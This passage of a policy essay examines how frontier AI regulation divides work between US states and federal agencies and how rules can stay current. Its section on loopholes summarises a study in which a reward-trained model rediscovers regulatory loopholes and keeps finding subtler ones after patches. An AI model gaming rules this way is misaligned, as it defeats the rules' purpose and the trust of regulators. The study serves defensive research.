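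Banking offers better evidence, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to win future jobs. It suggested that the likelier causes were concern for the local economy and, to some extent, fewer resources. California has both reasons to be lenient with AI companies, since many are based there and a small office receives their reports. In banking, the alternating schedule still helped, because the stricter federal examiners returned every other time.

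The effects of removing a second overseer are clearer still. In the early 2000s Georgia and other states passed laws against predatory mortgages. In 2004 the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, declared that such laws did not bind those banks. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in the affected states then made more loans with penalties for early repayment, a feature the state laws had restricted. Other lenders in the same counties also took more risks, apparently to compete. Many mortgages of that period failed a few years later, and in 2010 Congress gave the states much of their power back. The OCC had removed the state rules for national banks without putting equally strict ones in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to avoid that danger with frontier AI. It proposes that Congress override state frontier laws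 only after enacting a strong federal regime, and then only for the functions that regime performs.

When every overseer can act alone, each additional one might catch a dangerous model, but it might also stop a safe model, leak a file or bring a politically motivated lawsuit. This is a reason to have several governments look for problems but let fewer of them impose the most drastic remedies.

The FRONTIER Act's July text takes a step in this direction by giving state attorneys general an enforcement role. But once the US attorney general sues a company for violating the independent verification requirements, a state's own case against that company must wait. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle cheaply. Drafters could close this gap by letting states object to a settlement in court.

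### Have the states worked as laboratories?

The three frontier laws appeared within about a year, while Congress passed none. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* argues that the real choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. The record on speed so far supports that argument.

States have a weaker record of experimenting with different rules. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that differed from California's law and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that aligned it with California's law dropped the ban. Illinois's main addition to the shared template was a yearly audit. Utah's failed bill used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue but added a requirement that companies running popular chatbots have child-safety plans, according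 to Broadband Breakfast.

New York conformed its law to California's in March 2026, when California's had been in force for less than three months. That was too soon to learn from its results. The legislators may have copied it because it had survived a governor's veto threat and industry lobbying, or to spare companies a second set of rules. Both are sensible reasons, but neither is evidence that the law works.

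States do sometimes learn from each other's results. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that, in children's health insurance, states tended to copy others that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim later examined more than 700 state policies over seven decades. They found that until 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if its neighbours had. Since then, the best predictor has been whether the state is governed by the same party as the states that already have the policy. Democrats run all three states with frontier laws, and Utah's Republican-led legislature dropped its bill after the White House objected. This fits the newer pattern, but four states are too few to prove much.

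States also have a reason to leave experiments to others. Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that a state that tries a new policy bears the whole loss if it fails, while every other state can copy a success without taking that risk.

Comparing states is a poor way to study frontier AI rules. Volden could compare children in one state with children in another, but the same few companies build the AI models used in every state. If Illinois's audits make a developer more careful, Californians benefit too, so comparing the two states would understate the audits' effect. Comparing each company before and after the audits begin in 2028 would show more. States could learn most by varying policies that affect each state separately, such as how its own office investigates reports or whether it pays whistleblowers.

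### Dividing the work

The European Union divides AI oversight between the European Commission and 27 national governments, according to what is being regulated. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because a developer withholds information about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it obtains. The AI Office can also supervise a system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model.

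The EU AI Act generally bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, though they may adopt stricter laws on matters such as facial recognition in public places and workers' rights. This gives companies one rulebook, but national enforcers aren't equally capable. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission oversees models, so no national authority can step in under the Act if the Commission overlooks a danger or its staff are overstretched. National authorities could still use other laws, as Italy did in 2023 when it invoked privacy law against ChatGPT. A federal ceiling on state rules in the US would create the same dependence on one office, though the Commerce Secretary answers to one president while the Commission answers to 27 governments.

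A division for the United States could follow the kind of expertise each job needs.

| Job | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for weapons-related skills | Federal government | Needs classified knowledge and scarce specialists |
| Licensing evaluators | Federal government | One licence can serve every state |
| Receiving incident reports | One shared filing, open to states that can protect it | Avoids duplicate paperwork and extra copies |
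| Investigating and suing developers | Both | A second enforcer matters if the first is captured |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Both | Gives employees somewhere else to go |
| Rules on uses such as deepfakes and hiring | States | Effects are easier to compare between states |

ARI and Utah legislator Doug Fiefia would draw similar lines. The shared filing doesn't require preemption. California's law already lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of the state's. Other states could do the same, which would save companies work while leaving states free to return to their own rules if the federal one weakened.

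The FRONTIER Act has a clause preserving generally applicable laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so a similar suit could probably go ahead even under the July text's ceiling.

### Could one state halt a model for everyone?

Section 9(b) would probably not stop California from adopting the immediate shutdown power that its expert panel has proposed. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and it would bar a state from requiring approval before release, but it doesn't mention orders to stop a model. The Act's rule that only Commerce may halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk binds federal officials, not states. A court might still strike down a state order that contradicted a federal decision.

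A state that halts a model only within its borders would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack a hospital in California. To protect its residents, the state would have to stop the model everywhere, and then it would be deciding for the whole country. Courts have been wary of state laws that control conduct entirely outside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states, but the ban applied only to sales in California. California could more easily defend an order telling a San Francisco company to stop a training run, so the power to halt models would belong mainly to the few states where developers have their offices and computers.

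Wrongful halts would also be more common if every state had the power to halt a model. If each of 50 states had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly halting a given model nationwide, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 39 per cent. Most state attorneys general are elected, and some would gain politically from shutting down an unpopular company's product.

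European privacy law compromises by letting a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another authority leads the case. A board of all the national authorities can settle the matter for the whole European Union. An American version would need a quicker route to a national decision, because measures confined to one state would do little against a catastrophic risk.

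It would be better to let a state force a federal decision. An attorney general with evidence of an imminent catastrophe could send it to the Commerce Department, which would have perhaps two days to issue an order or explain its refusal. If it refused or said nothing, the state could ask the federal court in Washington to halt the model nationwide. A captured or distracted department could no longer block a halt by itself, but a state would still have to convince a judge. States would have some of the necessary evidence, because the July text would send incident reports and evaluators' referrals to attorneys general who opt in. Congress would have to write the deadline and the state's right to sue into the law, because the Secretary's power is optional and courts rarely compel an official to use such a power.

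## Can rules keep up with AI and still last?

If Congress writes a deadline or a right to sue into a statute, a later administration can't easily remove it, but officials also can't easily fix a deadline that turns out to be wrong. AI can change a great deal in a few months, while a law may have to survive several elections and years of lobbying. Officials who can update a rule quickly to keep up with AI can usually weaken it just as quickly.

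### Why companies need to believe a rule will last

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared how five countries regulated telephone companies. A phone company can't move its network once it is built, so a government can win votes by forcing prices below what the company needs to recover its investment. A company that expects this won't build the network. Levy and Spiller concluded that investment depends on credible limits on regulators' discretion. In countries with few other checks on government, those limits can take the form of rigid rules that later prove inefficient. Jamaica's phone company invested more when its licence guaranteed a rate of return than when a commission had wide discretion over its prices.

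AI developers have a similar reason to hold back if they expect a safety rule to disappear. Suppose a developer can build a permanent system for testing and logging its models for $30 million, and the system saves $12 million in each year that the law applies, compared with improvising for every deadline. The law applies this year, and there is a probability q each year that it will survive into the next. The expected number of years it applies is

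1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

so the system pays for itself when 12/(1 − q) > 30, which means q > 0.6. If the law has an even chance of surviving each year, it will last two years on average and the system will save only $24 million, so the developer improvises. If the chance is 90 per cent, the law will last ten years on average and the system will save $120 million.

Some developers would want such a system anyway, but auditors deciding whether to train staff and engineers deciding whether to join a new agency face the same calculation. Officials can also cause the problem without repealing anything, by rewriting the technical requirements every year so that a system that met the old version loses much of its value.

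### Thresholds that went out of date

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls did little good.

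Training compute, the usual measure for AI, is easy for developers to calculate and for officials to check. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how dangerous the model is.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains how the proxy weakened. For several years developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The results were fairly predictable, so a compute threshold picked out the models that mattered. By early 2025 leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their largest pretraining runs, partly because good training data was running short. Their models kept improving through "reasoning", in which a model uses more computing power to work through a problem as it answers. The EU's threshold counts training compute, and Caputo doubts that its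 wording can cover this new source of progress without a strained reading.

Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had hit a limit, but his argument holds either way, as long as other methods contribute a lot. California's definition captures some of those methods because it counts later fine-tuning, but it leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

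California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how political bargaining can make a legal definition go out of date faster. LawAI compares two versions of the bill. The first, from May 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have kept up as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that the model also cost more than $100 million to train. A regulator could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute.

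In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that the cost figure would have been obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. By outside estimates the run used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the model would have fallen below the compute threshold too.

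A fixed threshold can go wrong in two directions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the compute needed to reach a given level of skill falls to a third of what it was, while the largest training run grows fourfold.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match today's best model | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
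| Operations in the largest training run | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, a developer could match today's best model with 1/27 of the compute set by a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the newest models would use 64 times the threshold. Officials should lower the threshold if the law is meant to cover every model as dangerous as today's best, or raise it if the law is meant to cover only models at the frontier. Unless the legislature states its aim, officials won't know which way to adjust the threshold.

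LawAI describes an alternative that defines frontier models by how unfamiliar they are. Similarly, American chemical law counts a chemical as new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals already made in the country. Models would leave the category once regulators understood them. But someone would have to decide when that had happened, and a developer couldn't work it out alone.

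### Rules that did not last

A rule change is a correction if it serves the rule's original aim better in light of what people have learned, and a retreat if it gives up part of that aim. The reasons officials give are a poor guide to which it is, since people who want to abandon a rule usually say they are improving it. It is more useful to ask what evidence prompted the change and what replaced the lost protections, if any.

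President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and their protections for model weights. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected that the order relied on the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the government eventually abandoned the proposed rule. Putting the same duty on a firmer legal basis would have been a correction, but nobody did that, so this was a retreat. It was easy because a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone.

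Under a policy it first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had an argument for this, because a pause by one developer can hand the lead to a less careful one. But the public lost a protection that the company's new reports and roadmaps don't replace. This retreat shows why a pledge that each company can withdraw alone is hard to sustain under competition. A law that binds every developer removes that particular reason to withdraw.

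Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators delayed it once, then rewrote it in May 2026 after the federal government joined a court challenge. The new version is narrower and relies more on telling people when such a system affects them. The governor who signed the original had asked for changes, so some of the revisions may have fixed flaws in it. But the original law had never taken effect, so legislators couldn't have learned from its results.

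The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in August 2026. A law that entered into force in July moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay addressed a real problem, since the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. The law kept the high-risk rules and didn't delay those for general-purpose models. But companies that had prepared on time paid for compliance up to 16 months before rivals that had waited, and some of them may wait next time.

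The Commission first proposed tying the start date to when the standards were ready, with a final deadline. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But fixed dates don't prevent another delay if the standards are late again.

### Principles or specific rules

A legislature can make a requirement last longer by making it less specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a principle, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Companies can follow a specific rule with more certainty and regulators can enforce it more cheaply, but it goes out of date and encourages companies to treat compliance as a formality. A principle adapts better, especially when nobody yet knows which behaviour would achieve the aim, but it leaves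 companies unsure how to comply and costs more to enforce.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows. Their advice assumes, among other things, that risks are poorly understood and that developers can cope with uncertainty. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions fail, they say, relying more on rules may be better.

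The advice depends on the close oversight, because without officials who can judge a developer's choices, the developer decides what a principle means. Vague standards are also risky when the penalty is severe, as with the June order against Anthropic. A legislature could use principles for duties such as managing risk, where the first response to a failure is an instruction to do better, and reserve precise language for the grounds on which officials may halt a model.

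Under a principle in the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That wording could stay in the statute for decades, but two administrations could interpret it in opposite ways, so the same model could pass one year and fail the next without any change in the law.

### Who fills in the details

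Congress is slow to fill in details itself. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan split most of their June draft into 11 smaller bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. The issues had changed by November, when Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act included new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to Lau and colleagues.

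Agencies are faster, but they must usually publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer them and wait before the rule applies, which LawAI says can take from several months to several years. White House review of major rules adds several more months. Congress can shorten these steps or set deadlines. The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary narrow rulemaking power and requires three sets of rules within 180 days, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

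American agencies have also had less room to interpret unclear laws since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years before that, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. LawAI gives the example of an Energy Department rule that defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small, but in 2011 a court accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today the judges would ask which reading was better, and the department might lose.

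An agency that updated the meaning of "frontier model" without clear permission could face the same challenge. Congress can avoid most of the problem by explicitly telling the agency to define the term and keep it up to date. It would have to authorise changes to the measure as well as the threshold, because an agency with power only over compute thresholds might be unable to switch to a better measure. LawAI warns that very broad permission could raise constitutional objections, though in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to tighten the main limit on giving such power to agencies.

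*Loper Bright* also makes some rules more durable. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strict rules on internet providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, as control of the White House changed. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the latest version. The court had settled what the statute meant, so the dispute became harder to reopen. This gave companies more certainty but left supporters of the rules with no quick way to restore them.

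Private rule-makers could move faster than either Congress or agencies. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes "regulatory markets", an idea proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing methods do. As in Dean Ball's plan, developers would choose among licensed private regulators, which would turn that outcome into tests and requirements. The outcome could stay fixed while the tests changed every few months.

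Hadfield argues that this is more democratic than the present arrangement, in which companies and industry standards bodies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. Government would make that decision instead, and private bodies would work out the methods. But officials would have to check whether a private regulator's tests measured the outcome, which is hard because the science of testing is young. Developers might also pick the most lenient regulator, as they could under Ball's plan.

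### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have ended its transparency and audit duties and its freeze on state laws after three years. The clause made a compromise easier, because each side could accept something it disliked for a limited time. Because both parts would expire together, both sides also had a reason to renew them. Otherwise, developers would lose their protection from state rules and safety advocates would lose the audits.

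An expiry date weakens the law's commitment, so developers invest less in compliance as that date approaches. In the earlier example, a developer covered from the first day of a three-year law would save $36 million and would build the $30 million system. One that became large enough for coverage a year later would save only $24 million over the remaining two years. It would build the system only if it thought the chance of a three-year renewal was more than one in six.

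Laws can also lapse when almost everybody wants to keep them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a chemical-security programme, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly and the programme ended. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in 2025 during a federal budget dispute, and Congress then revived it temporarily. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft AI bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), included a section to reauthorise that law.

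Under a scheduled review, a rule stays in force while someone considers whether to change it, but the review may lead to no change. California reviews its definition of a frontier model every year, for example, but the review can only end in a recommendation. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the date, but the Act lets citizens sue, and courts have then set deadlines. To close military bases after the Cold War, Congress had an independent commission draw up a list. Once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to reject the whole list. A technical panel's proposed changes to an AI threshold could take effect in the same way. Legislators would then have to vote publicly to block an update, which they can now do by not acting.

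### What the Montreal Protocol left adjustable

The best-tested way to combine a lasting rule with changing numbers comes from environmental law. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the schedule for a chemical already on the list requires only an "adjustment", which binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after they receive formal notice. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. A country then proposes an adjustment six months before a meeting. If the meeting can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can decide,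 provided that it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries.

Governments used the procedure almost at once. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. No parliament had to ratify the new dates. However, governments needed an amendment to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't harm ozone. They agreed on it in 2016, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

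An AI statute could divide its contents in the same way.

| Part of the law | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| The aim, the main duties and the limits on officials' power | The legislature |
| The compute threshold, the list of required tests and reporting deadlines | The agency, after a technical panel's assessment, with six months' notice |
| The measure behind a threshold, such as a switch from compute to test results | The agency, with longer notice and a published comparison of old and new coverage |
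| New kinds of regulated business, such as cloud providers | The legislature |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. The Commission may change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks. But Winter and Bullock point out that it can't change the Act's focus on models rather than the companies that make them, so developers are often unsure whether altering a model creates a new one with its own duties. Caputo adds that the risk may increasingly come from agents and larger systems built around a model. The Act's focus on models may therefore become outdated before its threshold does.

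The Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI rules lack. A few large companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling the substitutes. AI developers have no substitute to sell if a rule holds back their best product. A chemical's effect on ozone is stable and can be measured in a laboratory, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's danger. The protocol's six months' notice for changes is slow for AI, so a law would need a temporary faster route for urgent ones.

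### Rules that can only tighten

A legislature that worries its rules will later be weakened could let an agency tighten them but never loosen them. US law does this for household appliance efficiency standards. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the standard for air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute forbade the change. Keeping the stronger standard helped manufacturers that had already begun redesigning their products.

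One-way adjustment also makes mistakes permanent, which can make officials reluctant to tighten at all. Suppose a stricter testing rule would bring benefits of $100 million a year for ten years if it works, and would cost $150 million a year if it doesn't, and that its success or failure becomes clear after one year. If officials can reverse it, a mistake costs $150 million. Tightening is then worthwhile when

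1,000p > 150(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rule works, so officials need to be only 13 per cent sure. If they can't reverse it, a mistake costs $1.5 billion over the ten years, and they need to be 60 per cent sure. Developers would also fight every tightening much harder. The result could be a looser rule than a reversible system would have produced.

It isn't always clear whether raising or lowering a compute threshold is safer. If officials could only lower it, the law would cover more and more old, well-understood models, and staff would have less time for new ones. The FRONTIER Act's July text only lets officials raise the threshold, so they couldn't bring smaller models under the law even if more efficient training made those models dangerous.

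It would be safer to make rules harder to loosen without forbidding it. The agency could tighten a rule through the ordinary procedure. To loosen one, it would need an independent panel to publish a finding that the change wouldn't raise the risk, and then the legislature would have a set period to object. Companies would know that a weaker rule was unlikely to arrive suddenly, and officials could still undo a mistake.

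### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock would postpone many of these choices. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that building a competent agency takes years. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. The preparations they propose include reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, security standards, much better pay for technical staff, and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Because they think these measures cost companies little, they would have governments spend almost without limit on them.

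They favour waiting partly because regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist. The rules described above disappeared quickly, but they were a president's order, a company's own pledge and laws that hadn't yet taken effect. Rules seem to become hard to remove once an agency runs them and companies have organised their work around them. If so, a modest duty that applies now may outlast an ambitious one that starts in three years, which supports beginning with reports and testing.

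An agency can also lose its capacity, because it depends on yearly budgets and experts who leave are hard to replace. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the Commerce Department's testing office in law. The June draft would have done so, with $300 million over three years.

They leave out broader emergency powers because they worry that governments would abuse them, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But Commerce improvised such a power with its June directive, less than two months after they published the essay. Preparing to regulate therefore probably has to include a halting power with proper limits. They accept that preparation may stop being enough if serious dangers appear, but don't say what evidence would show that it has. A legislature could specify that evidence in advance, for example by making stricter duties apply automatically once an evaluator confirms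 a particular capability. Winter and Bullock themselves list such conditional rules among the ways to keep a law flexible.

Hadfield starts from a similar worry but focuses on what must be in place before the law can regulate anything. Governments register companies, cars, doctors and pesticides, and courts and agencies rely on those registers. The United States has no equivalent for AI models. She would require developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how large the models are, what data they were trained on, which tests they passed or failed, and what risks the developer knows about. Models wouldn't have to meet any standard to be registered. She would also require AI agents to have a registered identity, so that a person harmed by one could find out whom to sue.

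A register should stay useful longer than a safety standard, because officials need to know which models exist however they decide to regulate them. Under Hadfield's plan, businesses that buy a model would have to check its registration, just as employers check that a recruit may legally work. That would spread the work of enforcement and reach foreign developers. Officials could also halt a model by suspending its registration, so a legislature would need to attach the same limits and court review as for any other halting order.

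### Loopholes at machine speed

Companies have long looked for ways to obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, and AI may make this much easier. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. They reconstructed 32 of these from real regulations that officials had amended after people found loopholes, and removed the amendments. They then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for better outcomes under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes.

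On average the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Search methods that had the same budget but didn't retrain the model found between 43 and 54 per cent. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers patched the rules and continued. The model kept finding loopholes after the patches, but they were subtler.

The real loopholes were public, so the model may have read about some of them in its original training. It also found planted loopholes in invented settings, which memory can't easily explain. Another AI model simulated the consequences and judged the matches. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases, so its errors are unlikely to account for the main result. The larger limitation is that the simulation had no courts or investigators. A judge can reject a scheme that follows the letter of a law but plainly defeats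 its purpose, and a company may avoid a legal trick that would embarrass it.

The speed at which AI could find loopholes is still a serious problem. If it takes F months to find a new loophole and P months to close it, the share of time a rule has an open loophole is P/(F + P). If finding one takes two years and closing it takes one, that share is a third. If AI cuts the search to one month and closing still takes a year, it rises to 92 per cent. Even if the agency closed loopholes in a month, the rule would have one open half the time.

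This complicates the advice to move from principles to specific rules over time, since specific rules are the easiest to get around. Tax law offers a partial answer. Since 2013, Britain has had a general rule that lets the authorities cancel the benefit of abusive tax arrangements even when they fit the wording of the law. An AI statute could likewise let a regulator treat a developer as covered if it had split a training run among several companies mainly to stay under a threshold. This would leave honest companies less certain of how the law applies to them, so the statute could require an independent panel to agree first that an arrangement was abusive, much as a panel gives its opinion in British tax cases.

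Regulators can also search for loopholes themselves. Liu and colleagues found that the loopholes their model discovered gave clues about how to close them. An agency could have a capable model look for loopholes in a draft rule before publishing it, then repeat the test with each new generation of models. It would need access to models about as good as the companies' own, and the legal authority to act on what it found without waiting for the next rulemaking to end.

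## Can one regime do well on every criterion at once?

Most conflicts between aims have remedies, such as quick court review or assigned evaluators. But a remedy for one conflict can make another worse, and a country has to fund and staff all of its remedies at once. For example, an agency needs the same specialists to search its draft rules for loopholes, inspect developers, read incident reports and judge whether a model is dangerous.

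### The case that a country must choose

The clearest limit is the number of skilled staff. Suppose an agency has 40 specialists, as many as the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. Keeping one expert on duty around the clock takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers about 35. Two such posts, one for cyberattacks and one for biological threats, take ten people. Placing two evaluators at each of eight developers takes another 16. That leaves 14 to review incidents, update the rules, check private auditors and protect the files.

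More funding helps, but slowly. In October, Britain promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute still has to find people with the right skills, and developers can pay them more.

A law also cannot grant a power only to officials who will use it well. A register of who owns AI chips would help an honest regulator find a secret training project, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it. The paper also calls perfect privacy and perfect verification "fundamentally in tension", even with techniques that hide most of the data.

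The problem is immediate in Washington because, if Congress created a halting power in 2027, the Trump administration would hold it until January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after the company's chief executive lobbied for months. A *New York Times* investigation found that some of the companies Commerce then approved had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate. None of this proves regulatory capture, but legislators who want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model must decide whether to trust this department with that power now or wait two years.

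The conflicts are also linked, so easing one can bring on the next:

- **Secrecy and abuse.** Confidential files are safer from thieves, but officials can hide abuse or neglect in them. A legislature can let an inspector general, an outside advocate and its own auditors read the files too, though each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Admitting fewer people lowers that risk, but a small circle of insiders is easier for the agency or the industry to win over.
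- **Leniency and capture.** A regulator that waives fines for developers that report incidents can look as if it is doing them favours. It could answer the suspicion by publishing each report and its response. Developers would then face the lawsuits and bad publicity that made them reluctant to report in the first place.
- **Discretion and change.** Fixed rules leave companies little to lobby about, but AI soon outgrows them. Letting the agency update the rules solves that problem and makes the agency worth lobbying again.

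Compromise may still be possible despite these chains. Suppose each remedy replaces a problem with another r times as large, so that n remedies leave a problem r^n times the size of the original. If r is one half, three remedies leave an eighth of the problem. If r is 1, the problem stays the same size, and if r is more than 1, it grows. Letting inspectors read files on the premises without keeping copies probably has a low r, while publishing every incident report may have a high one. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, and limited staff would cap the number of remedies even if every r were low.

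### The case that power and restraint can grow together

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, makes the best-known historical argument that limits can make a government stronger. English kings had often broken their promises to lenders, as when Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, met regularly and had to agree before the Crown could change the terms of its loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that the government could borrow more because lenders trusted it more once it could no longer easily cheat them.

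A similar mechanism could work for AI, with developers supplying information as lenders supplied money. A developer that expects officials to punish criticism will tell them as little as it can, but it may tell them more if it can rely on a court. Limits on state abuse would then also improve the government's access to information.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more broadly in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to control it, through voters, courts, the press and associations. In their account, a state that gets too far ahead of society becomes despotic, and one that is too weak leaves people exposed to violence or oppressive custom. When state and society are in balance, growth in either pushes the other to keep up. Consistent with this view, Mark Dincecco found that between 1650 and 1913, European states with centralised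 taxation and parliamentary control of spending generally raised more revenue per person than fragmented, absolutist ones.

The English case has drawn strong criticism. Gregory Clark found no break in the returns on private capital and land around 1688, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the cost of government borrowing stayed high and unstable for decades afterwards, and moved with wars and Dutch interest rates. David Stasavage found that borrowing was cheaper when the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors, were in power. The theory in *The Narrow Corridor* is harder to test, because readers can usually decide which side was too strong only after seeing how a country turned out.

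Stasavage's finding makes the English lesson harder to apply to AI. If the promise to repay was believable partly because creditors had friends in power, the closest AI equivalent would be a legislature friendly to developers, which is close to capture. English lenders could also refuse to lend, while people a model might harm have nothing comparable to withhold.

England's case differs from frontier AI in two other ways. Anyone can see whether a government has repaid a loan, but outsiders may never learn whether officials ignored a warning about a model. England also had decades to build trust and could recover from a default, while an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to recover. The history still gives good reason to doubt that a strong state must be unrestrained, but it offers little help with the other criteria, such as protecting files from leaks or keeping rules up to date.

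### Giving different jobs to different bodies

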